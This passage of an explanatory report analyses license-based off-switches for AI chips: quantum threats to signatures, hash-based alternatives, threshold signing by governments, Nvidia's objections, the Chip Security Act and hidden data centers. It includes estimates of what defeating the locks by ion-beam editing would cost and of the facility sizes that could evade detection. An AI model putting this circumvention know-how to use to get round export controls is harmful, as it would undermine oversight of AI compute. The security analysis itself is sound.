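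Both designs are vulnerable to theft from the authorizer, which holds a private key in one and a copy of every shared secret in the other. But a thief would have to copy 12.5 terabytes of shared secrets to unlock a million chips with 10,000 shared-secret blocks each, compared with 32 bytes for a private key. The authorizer could also divide the shared secrets among several sites, so that one theft would expose only some of the chips.

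### How close a quantum attack is

Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key is a point on the curve,

Q = dG,

which the authorizer gets by adding a fixed point G to itself d times. There is a shortcut for calculating Q from d, but none is known for going back. On a 256-bit curve, an ordinary computer would need about 2^128 steps to find d. A large enough quantum computer could find it with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994.

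Estimates of how large a quantum computer is "large enough" use two kinds of qubit, the quantum version of a bit. Physical qubits are the actual devices, which make frequent errors. A logical qubit combines many physical qubits to correct those errors. The running time depends largely on the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation.

In March 2026, researchers at Google Quantum AI reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a quantum computer could break a 256-bit curve with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They calculated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* gives the running time as 18 minutes. An estimate from four years earlier,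 cited in *Quantum Horizon* (2026), was 317 million physical qubits for a one-hour attack.

The number of operations has kept falling since then. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a public contest to improve the main step of the attack. In about two months, contestants cut the product of the logical qubits and Toffoli gates that step needs by 86 percent, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026).

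In November, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, showed how to divide the attack into 102 shorter runs. Each needs 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, so its cost by the same measure is

1,246 × 11.9 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^10,

which is 3.9 times less than the single long run they use for comparison. The total work is almost nine times greater than for three attempts at the long run. But a shorter run leaves less time for errors, so a less reliable machine could complete it.

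Other kinds of hardware might need far fewer physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 29,588 cat qubits could break a 256-bit curve in about an hour. These qubits strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and the estimate assumes that kind practically never happens. Even the paper's smallest example requires about two months between such errors, far longer than anyone has measured. Most of the team work for Alice & Bob, a company developing these qubits.

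Another company, Oratomic, put the requirement at about 26,000 single-atom qubits running for ten days. Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin's cryptography* notes that all nine authors own shares in Oratomic. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) more cautiously estimates that useful quantum computers will need between a few hundred thousand and a few million physical qubits.

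No quantum computer comes close yet. *Quantum Horizon* reports that the hardware available in 2026 has roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and that the best demonstrations have reached no more than about 100 logical qubits. Progress may not be gradual, though. Physics World reports that Google's researchers warn it depends on overcoming particular obstacles to scaling.

An off-switch would be an easier target than a Bitcoin payment in transit, which an attacker has about ten minutes to intercept. The authorizer's public key stays in the chips for years, so a machine that took ten days to break it would still be fast enough. If the chips were split into 100 batches, each with its own key, that machine would need almost three years to break them all, but one that took an hour per key would need about four days.

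Longer keys wouldn't help much either. Google's circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, so a 521-bit curve, the longest in common use, would need about 2,300 logical qubits instead of 1,200. RSA, the older alternative, is also vulnerable. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that 22,593 cat qubits could break a common 2,048-bit RSA key in just over three days.

A design that relied only on elliptic curves could be breakable by the time it was common. *ECDSA.Fail* cites a forecast that a 256-bit curve will be broken between 2027 and 2033, though such forecasts are very uncertain. On the development estimate given earlier, chips with security blocks would not be widespread before mid-2032, and they would then be in use for several more years. Google aims to move to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029. Much of that move can happen through software updates, but a chip with its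 signature circuit wired in would need replacing.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Designers of security blocks no longer have to wait for quantum-resistant public-key algorithms to be standardized. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalized ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and two signature methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. It had approved two simpler signature methods, LMS and XMSS, in 2020. Petrie's 2025 statement that quantum-resistant algorithms were "still undergoing review" was therefore already out of date, although other candidates are still under review.

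ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS rely only on a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short digest. These hash-based schemes are a middle option for an off-switch because the chip stores no secret, as with elliptic curves, but their security depends on assuming much less about the mathematics. The best general quantum attack would need about 2^128 steps to reverse a 256-bit hash.

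A hash-based signature relies on hashes being easy to compute but impractical to reverse. To prepare to sign a digit from 0 to 15, the authorizer picks a secret number, hashes it 15 times in a row and publishes the result. To sign the digit 6, it reveals the value after six hashes. The chip hashes that value nine more times and checks that it matches the published result. An attacker could turn the 6 into a 7 by hashing the revealed value once, so the signature includes check digits that go down when the other digits go up, and lowering a check digit would require reversing a hash. A 256-bit digest needs 64 digits and three check digits. Verifying each digit takes the chip 7.5 hashes on average, or about 500 for the whole signature.

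Each set of secret numbers can safely sign only one message. LMS therefore combines as many as 2^25 sets, about 33 million, in a tree of hashes. The value at the top of the tree is the public key, which the factory could wire into the chip.

The size of such a block has to come from a rough estimate. A compact circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes around 10,000 gates. Storing about 1,000 bits of intermediate values might take another 6,000, and the counter, nonce generator and control logic perhaps 4,000. That makes 20,000 gates, or 80,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

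10,000 × 80,000 / (80 × 10^9) = 1 percent

of a chip with as many transistors as the H100.

ML-DSA needs more memory. A block would have to hold about 35,000 bits while checking a signature, which takes 210,000 transistors at six per bit. The whole block might need 300,000 transistors. The table compares these estimates with the larger of the elliptic-curve circuits discussed earlier.

| Signature method | Transistors per block | Share of chip, 1,000 blocks | Share of chip, 10,000 blocks | Size of one signature |
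|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve, 256-bit | 124,000 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 64 bytes |
| LMS | 80,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 3 kB |
| SLH-DSA | 100,000 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 7.9 kB |
| ML-DSA | 300,000 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 2.4 kB |

The estimates for the quantum-resistant methods could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, a thousand blocks of any type would fit in less than 1 percent of the chip, and ten thousand hash-based blocks in about 1 to 3 percent. Speed shouldn't be a problem, because at about 1,000 clock cycles per hash, a compact LMS circuit would take roughly 600,000 cycles per signature, fewer than the elliptic-curve circuits described earlier.

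Delivering the signatures is harder. If each of its 10,000 blocks had a separate LMS signature, a chip would receive 30 megabytes per renewal instead of 0.64. At the 231,000 signatures per second calculated earlier for a million chips, the authorizer would also use up all 33 million in less than five minutes.

Signing many nonces at once is a standard remedy for both problems. The authorizer hashes the nonces together in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value is left, then signs only that value. Each block receives the signature and the hashes that connect its nonce to the signed value. With 10,000 blocks, each one needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. If the authorizer combined each minute's requests from a million chips, it would make only 2.6 million signatures in five years.

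LMS is also dangerous if the authorizer ever uses the same set of secret numbers for two different messages, because an attacker could combine the revealed values to forge a license. This conflicts with Petrie's advice to keep several backups of the signing keys, since a restored backup might not record which sets the authorizer had already used. Each signing site could instead have its own part of the tree. SLH-DSA avoids the problem, but its signatures are more than twice as long.

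### When mixing designs helps

Mixing several kinds of block, as Petrie recommends, protects a chip only if every part worth using depends on every kind.

Suppose a chip has 9,000 elliptic-curve blocks and 1,000 shared-secret blocks, and a state breaks the curve. If every core and every main data route needs both kinds, the state still has to open the 1,000 shared-secret blocks on each chip. But if those blocks are all in 13 of the chip's 132 cores, the state can switch those cores off and keep about 90 percent of the cores. It would lose even less if the shared-secret blocks controlled only a function it didn't need, such as a video decoder on a chip used for training.

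The design also needs many backup blocks. After the signatures fail, an attacker with an ion beam can ignore the elliptic-curve blocks and edit only the others. At ten minutes and $67 per edit, 100 backup blocks would add only $6,700 to the cost of attacking each chip. It would take about 1,125 blocks to reach the covert group's limit of $75,000. At a more realistic two hours per edit, 94 would be enough.

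Combining different kinds of block helps less if they would fail for the same reason. Elliptic curves and RSA are a poor combination because Shor's algorithm breaks both. Shared-key and shared-secret blocks both store their bits in antifuses, so a good way of reading antifuses would threaten both. Hash-based signature blocks and shared-secret blocks share fewer weaknesses, since the first kind contains no secret and the second doesn't depend on a signature. Neither protects against an insider who alters the masks for the whole chip.

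A single block could also require two signatures of different types. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend such hybrid schemes during the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. This makes sense for ML-DSA, which is fairly new, because an attacker would have to break both it and the elliptic-curve signature. Adding an elliptic-curve signature to LMS would achieve less, because both methods rely on a hash function and a serious flaw in it could undermine both.

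Baker and colleagues apply a similar principle to treaties. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, power sensors and whistleblower programs. A state that cheats has to deceive every layer, because evidence from any one of them can expose it. On a chip, attackers have to defeat every security block only if the layout forces them to. Otherwise, they will defeat the weakest blocks and use the parts of the chip behind them.

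### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari argues that the right level of protection depends on the attacker, and he distinguishes three tiers. Commercial actors mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or the license check, or disguise what their chips are doing. Signed firmware and similar existing techniques can stop them in principle. Well-resourced non-state groups can also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, though only on selected chips. For these two tiers, he wants circumvention to cost more than compliance.

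States, the third tier of attackers, can edit circuits, probe wires inside a chip and reverse-engineer the whole design. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips individually. He considers a backdoor added during design or manufacturing the more serious threat, because it would affect an entire production run.

He concludes that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof against states, as long as tampering leaves detectable evidence. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and sends inspectors to check them. If a treaty member attacked its own AI chips, inspectors could find the damage or notice that registered chips were missing.

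Whether an attack would be too expensive for a state depends on the chip's design. Editing 10,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips would take many centuries of machine time. But if each chip had a single checkpoint that took two hours to edit, ten ion-beam machines could finish 10,000 chips in twelve weeks for about $8 million, which a state could easily afford.

Inspectors also have to find broken seals in time. At the speed assumed earlier, a state that unlocked 100,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so a yearly inspection might come long after the state had finished its model. Seals also can't reveal a backdoor added in the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious attack, because the altered chip would arrive with its seal intact.

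The biggest limit of evidence is that it helps only where inspectors can reach the chip. Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects. The agency also can't shut down a facility remotely. North Korea removed the agency's seals and expelled its inspectors in December 2002. Although the world knew about the violation, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. AI chips are also harder to trace than nuclear material, because they give off no radiation that border guards could detect.

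Tamper evidence therefore suits declared data centers under a treaty best. Exported chips that might disappear need stronger resistance, such as the tamper response that Petrie and Aarne propose. Even thousands of security blocks would mainly delay a state that openly seizes chips. If the state had 100 ion-beam machines and each edit took ten minutes, opening 1,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips would take about two years, which is most of the three years that an AI chip stays useful.

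## Who signs the licenses, and whether anyone will require them

A state that can't afford to open thousands of blocks on each chip could attack the authorizer instead. A single private key may license a million chips, so protecting it matters as much as any safeguard built into the chips. The authorizer also has to stay in operation, because lawfully used chips halt when it stops.

### Theft, loss and broken connections

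| What happens | Smuggled chips | Lawful chips |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the private key | Run for as long as the thief signs for them | Keep running |
| The authorizer loses every copy of the key | Halt when their licenses run out | Halt too, and may never run again |
| The connection to the authorizer fails | Halt when their licenses run out | Halt too, unless licenses arrive by another route |

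A thief with the signing key can let chips run but can't halt anyone else's, since there is no "off" message to forge. Lawful owners would notice nothing, so the theft could stay hidden for years. Designs that use serial numbers are an exception, because a hacker with the stolen key and access to a lawful data center could halt its chips by giving each one a license with the highest possible serial number. The chip would then reject every later genuine license.

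After discovering that its signing key was stolen, the authorizer needs its chips to stop accepting licenses signed with that key. With firmware licensing, the manufacturer can sign new firmware that contains a new public key, but a smuggler with forged licenses has no reason to install it. If the public key is wired into the chip, nobody can change it.

Losing the key hurts lawful owners more. If the authorizer lost every copy of a wired-in key, all the chips that depend on it would halt permanently once their licenses ran out. For a million chips at $25,000 each, that would disable $25 billion of hardware. Even a temporary outage would be expensive. A chip that stays useful for three years loses about $23 of its value per day, so a million halted chips would lose about $23 million a day, not counting the work they failed to do. A country at war with the chips' owners might therefore prefer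 destroying the key to stealing it.

A broken connection is easier to work around than a failed signing service, because licenses can travel by satellite or on a disk. If the authorizer's signing service fails, the chips can run only until their reserve of licensed use runs out. A larger reserve would keep them running longer during an outage, but it would also let a diverted chip run longer.

### Protecting the key

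Banks and other companies keep important keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign messages without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the authorizer's computers can't easily copy a key from such a device but may be able to send it signing requests. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates.

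The module therefore needs limits of its own, such as a daily maximum number of licenses for each owner. Signing many nonces at once makes such limits harder to enforce, because the module would receive a single hash that could cover any number of licenses. To enforce a maximum, it would have to receive the individual requests and combine them itself.

Using separate keys for separate batches of chips limits the damage if one key is stolen or lost, provided the keys aren't all stored in the same module. Suppose a manufacturer divides a million chips among 100 keys, so that each key licenses 10,000 chips. One stolen key is still enough for the covert group if it can get the whole matching batch. But if the manufacturer mixes the batches before shipping, a group that buys 10,000 chips at random will find only about 100 that match its stolen key. With mixing, if the authorizer loses a key, every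 data center loses the use of about 1 percent of its chips, instead of one data center losing the use of them all.

Backing up the signing key protects against loss but gives thieves more places to steal it from. Suppose each site holding the key has a 1 percent chance per year of a theft and a 1 percent chance of losing its copy. With three full copies, the chance of losing them all is one in a million, but the chance of at least one theft rises to 3 percent. If the authorizer instead splits the key among the three sites so that any two can sign, the chance that a thief can forge licenses falls to about one in 3,400, but the chance of losing the key rises to the same level.

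Longer licenses give the authorizer more time to recover from any of these problems. In a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, suggests renewing licenses every six months. Short outages would then be almost harmless, but a covert group that acquired 10,000 newly licensed chips could perform about 6.4 × 10^25 operations before the licenses expired, nearly two thirds of the 10^26 reporting threshold. Under Foster's proposal, the chip would compare the license's expiry date with a trusted timer each time it started. It would need to check while running too, or it could keep working past the expiry date until someone restarted it.

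### When three of five governments must sign

Foster also wants to stop any one country from controlling the licenses. He observes that a small group of democracies controls the technology needed to make advanced chips, and says that scientists he knows abroad deeply mistrust the US government. In his example, any four of six countries could together issue a license. He adds that the system should be able to work without Taiwan, which might not survive a war as an independent country.

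A slightly smaller case is easier to follow. Suppose the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan share the key, and any three can sign. The standard method for splitting a secret, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides it in a curve. If the secret is 7, the authorizer might choose the curve

y = 7 + 3x + 2x²

and give the five governments its heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three points fix a curve of this kind. The first three governments, for example, can calculate the secret as

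3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

Infinitely many such curves pass through two points. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a huge prime number, so two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

Threshold signing lets the governments sign a license without reassembling the key, which would put all of it in one place where someone could copy it. Each government's module uses its share of the key to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into an ordinary signature that the chip can check. The governments can also periodically replace their shares without changing the key, so that a share stolen before a replacement can't be combined with one stolen after it.

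This works well for elliptic-curve signatures but is awkward for the hash-based ones that resist quantum computers, because hashes lack the necessary arithmetic structure. Each of the five governments could instead have its own hash-based key, and the chip could require valid signatures from three of them. On the earlier estimate for the hash-based scheme LMS, checking three signatures would take about 1.8 million clock cycles, or 18 milliseconds at a slow clock speed. But the chip would have those five particular governments' keys permanently in its wiring.

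In either version, three governments can license a chip, and three can block a license by refusing to sign. In general, if k of n governments must sign, forging a license takes k stolen shares and blocking one takes n − k + 1 refusals. For a given n, raising k therefore makes forgery harder but blocking easier. The table assumes that each government has an independent 5 percent chance of having its share stolen over the chips' lifetime, and a 5 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign at any given renewal.

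| Governments that must sign | Chance that a thief can forge licenses | Chance that a renewal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 33,000 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% |

If licenses are renewed daily and each renewal requires three signatures, a renewal would fail about every two and a half years. If it requires four, one would fail every six or seven weeks, and if it requires five, every four or five days. A reserve of a few days would cover most isolated failures. On the same assumptions, in Foster's example, which requires four signatures out of six, a thief would have about a one in 12,000 chance of succeeding, and about one renewal in 450 would fail.

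The five shares probably wouldn't be compromised or withheld independently of one another. All five governments might buy the same model of security module, and a flaw in it could expose every share. Governments would also tend to refuse together, because allies often take the same side in a dispute. If Taiwan lost its share in a war and the United States withdrew, the other three could still license chips, but each would have a veto.

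The key that anchors the security of internet domain names depends on several people in this way. ICANN, which coordinates the names, keeps the key in modules at two US sites, and at least three of a site's seven officers must take part before it can sign anything. In February 2020, a safe that wouldn't open delayed the signing by several days, but this caused no disruption because ICANN signs well in advance.

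Governments that license AI chips jointly would have a harder job than a single licensor, because they would disagree about who should get licenses. Each would need its own way to check requests, or it would just be approving another government's list. With firmware licensing, they would also have to share control of the manufacturer's firmware key, since anyone with that key can remove the license check.

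A treaty between rivals needs a different rule. If China held one share of five and US allies held the rest, the allies could license their own chips and deny licenses to China's. China and the United States would presumably each insist that no license be valid without its own signature. Either country could then halt the other's chips, including those in hospitals and research laboratories.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

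China has already objected to the possibility of such a switch. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulators cited claims from US experts that the chips could track their users' location or be disabled remotely. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor.

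In August, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in way to disable chips creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." The company says good security depends on several layers of protection, so that no one weakness can shut down a system. It also points out that its processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a shutdown could be dangerous.

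Its historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws, and the government abandoned the program after strong public opposition. CSIS adds that European and Asian firms marketed alternatives by promoting their privacy, and that US companies lost sales.

Nvidia also rejects the comparison with phones that their owners can find or erase remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Customers abroad who believed Nvidia's chips had a kill switch might choose another supplier.

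### What a public lock changes

Nvidia's post is mainly about switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent. With a license-based off-switch, the manufacturer could publish the design, name the authorizer and state in the sales contract when a license may be refused. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of a bill on chip tracking, describes a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access. A publicly documented off-switch would not fit that description, and independent researchers could look for flaws in it before the chips went on sale.

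The lock also differs from the Clipper chip, which let government agencies read private messages. A license check needs no access to the owner's data, and someone who stole the signing key could run smuggled chips but couldn't read that data. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data agencies needed to recover a Clipper key. After about 65,000 (2^16) tries on average, a user could find false data that the chip accepted, and then encrypt messages that the government couldn't read. The comparable attack on an off-switch is forging a license, which would take about 2^128 steps at standard key lengths.

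Splitting the key partly addresses the objection about a single point of failure. A hacker would have to break into three governments to forge a license, or disable three to stop licenses from being issued. But splitting the key doesn't help if a design error locks the chips.

Publishing the design cannot answer the objection about user control. Owners would know about the lock but couldn't be allowed to switch it off, because then smugglers could too. A hospital that bought time on such chips would depend on governments it had no say in. Engineering can't remove this dependence, so those who favor a lock have to argue that the benefit is worth it.

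Foreign buyers may also doubt that the chips match the published design. Even taking a chip apart might not resolve that doubt, because of the lookalike cells described earlier. Denying that a lock exists doesn't seem to resolve it either. China questioned Nvidia about the H20, which the company said had no lock. A real lock would give buyers much stronger grounds for suspicion, though those in allied countries might accept it more readily if their own governments held shares of the key.

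Buyers have turned away from American products before. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have canceled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because of cost and partly because of concerns about US control through its software. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, describes how Congress put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. The column opposes even location tracking for AI chips. A lock that can halt a chip would give foreign competitors a stronger selling point than location tracking would.

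### The Chip Security Act

At the start of December 2026, no US law required an off-switch in AI chips. The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to passing, deals with chip location. Its first version, from May 2025, would also have required the Commerce Department to study stronger measures. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* explains that these could have included slowing chips down or disabling them with a kill switch.

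Supporters now present the bill as a ban on kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" them and says that the Fund doesn't want them either. In its replies to Nvidia, the Fund defends location checks by saying that they could not affect a chip's operation, so its defense does not extend to a lock.

Under a July 2025 draft of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), nothing in the Act is to be "construed as directing" the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." The Act would not instruct the department to require an off-switch, but it would not forbid the department from requiring one under other laws. Commerce already has broad authority over advanced chip exports, as The Standard notes, and might try to make a lock a condition of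 an export license.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, which supports the bill, describes a clause in that version that bars the required mechanisms from affecting how chips function. Exporters could comply through location checks, site inspections or, in some cases, certificates from a US-headquartered company.

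The revisions also gave the industry more time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by an author who claims no legal expertise, compares the March text with the original. The deadline for the first mechanisms moved from 180 days after enactment to one year. Commerce would have two years, instead of one, to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, and Commerce could decide not to require them at all. The March text required the rules to include a duty to report chips that fail a check, but under the 28 June version (US House of Representatives, 2026), the rules "may include" one.

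The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that it was due to go into the Senate's version, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put all three in the final package on 3 December. People familiar with the talks told her that the three bills had changed very little. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, so it was not yet clear whether the clause on kill switches would survive.

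The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip makers, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that, in an earlier letter, the association and other industry groups asked for a full technical review before any legislation and warned that the costs could be too high.

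CSIS estimates that Nvidia could add location checks with a firmware update costing less than $1 million and a network of trusted servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small for a company of Nvidia's size. Isolated data centers can't respond to checks over the internet, but the bill would let them use inspections instead. CSIS's objection about missing signals is harder to answer. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may just be switched off.

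The claim that tracking is infeasible has become hard to defend. Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. They were discussing location tracking, though, and the association's words "new" and "untested" would be accurate for security blocks, which nobody has reported building in silicon.

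### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia changed its public position and said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool it had introduced in December 2025. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* explains that the tool will verify which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

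The announcement came during a political crisis for the company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that appears in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that he returned 11 days later and was about to face questions in Congress.

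Fleet Intelligence can't halt a chip, and a dishonest customer could remove it, though missing reports would give Nvidia a reason to inspect the site or refuse further sales. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center processors, according to CBS News, or about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The new requirement will increase the number covered, but it may not apply to smugglers who buy through a shell company that isn't a cloud provider.

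### Foster's bill for 2027

In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under the export rules. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsored, included only the tracking. He has now announced a stricter bill for 2027. According to Infobae, it would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting.

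Foster has published no text for the new bill, but he described some of his thinking in his talk. He said the locks would be most useful in countries with "intermediate levels of trust". Owners would have to report how they use the chips each time they renew a license, which would give governments regular leverage over companies that stopped reporting. He also hopes international meetings on AI safety would achieve more if they had to settle the conditions for a license.

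He believes that Nvidia's processor modules already contain a trusted timer and that secure startup may need only a firmware change. But from reading Nvidia's manuals, he thinks a debugging mode may bypass secure startup, and he leaves this problem open. Exported chips would have to lack that mode, because their owners could otherwise use it to skip the license check.

The bill's prospects improved with the November elections, but it would still need Republican support. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Foster worked with Republicans on the Chip Security Act, whose Senate sponsor is Tom Cotton. However, that bill was acceptable partly because a clause prevents it from being read as requiring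 the kind of lock Foster now proposes.

### How long locks would take to spread

If Congress passed Foster's bill at the end of 2027 and development began then, locked chips would become widespread between mid-2033 and the end of 2035, based on Aarne and colleagues' estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and 4 more years for the chips to spread. A firmware lock could arrive sooner, but attackers could defeat it more cheaply. Ansari warns that these development times are about as long as the period in which chip manufacturing will remain concentrated enough for a few governments to control it.

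Chips already in use would have no lock unless their owners installed one. If 1 percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips escaped control and each performed like an H100, they could do 10^26 operations in about two weeks. These chips will wear out or become uneconomic over several years, but a group that can't get newer ones may run them longer than a commercial owner would.

A US law can't put a lock in a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes in China, and such chips are becoming more common. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall. Under the July 2025 draft of the location-check bill, Commerce would assess foreign competitors every year and could waive the bill's requirements if foreign chips were undermining its goals and wider export rules had failed to solve the problem.

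A lock also doesn't stop lawful owners from renting out their chips. As CSIS points out, a licensed chip in Singapore could be running jobs for a US university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same in both cases. To prevent rentals to the contractor, the authorizer would have to make licenses depend on who the owner's customers are.

### Chips that nobody can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that as training a dangerous model takes less computing power, an international agreement on AI would first fail at finding chips that are already hidden. The agreement would also have to keep monitored chips from being misused and new chips from going to unmonitored places.

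Off-switches help mainly with monitored and new chips. A new chip with a lock would stop working once its license ran out, even in a hidden building, so inspectors wouldn't need to find it. They would still have to find older and foreign chips that have no lock.

Ownership records leave a large gap. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. The facilities Epoch AI has located hold only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

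Satellites can find big data centers by their cooling equipment. For each facility, the table lists what Koopmanschap and Barten describe as visible and how long a given amount of training would take at the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier.

| H100s in the facility | What is visible from outside | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
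| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties. Two would ban training above 10^27 operations, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. A hidden facility with 1,000 chips would take about 80 years to reach the highest limit but only a month to reach the lowest. Better training methods push the limits down over time, because they let developers train a model of the same ability with fewer operations.

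The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure is thin. It comes from one analysis of satellite images, in which a program recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, and informers could reveal sites that don't stand out in satellite images. But these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection.
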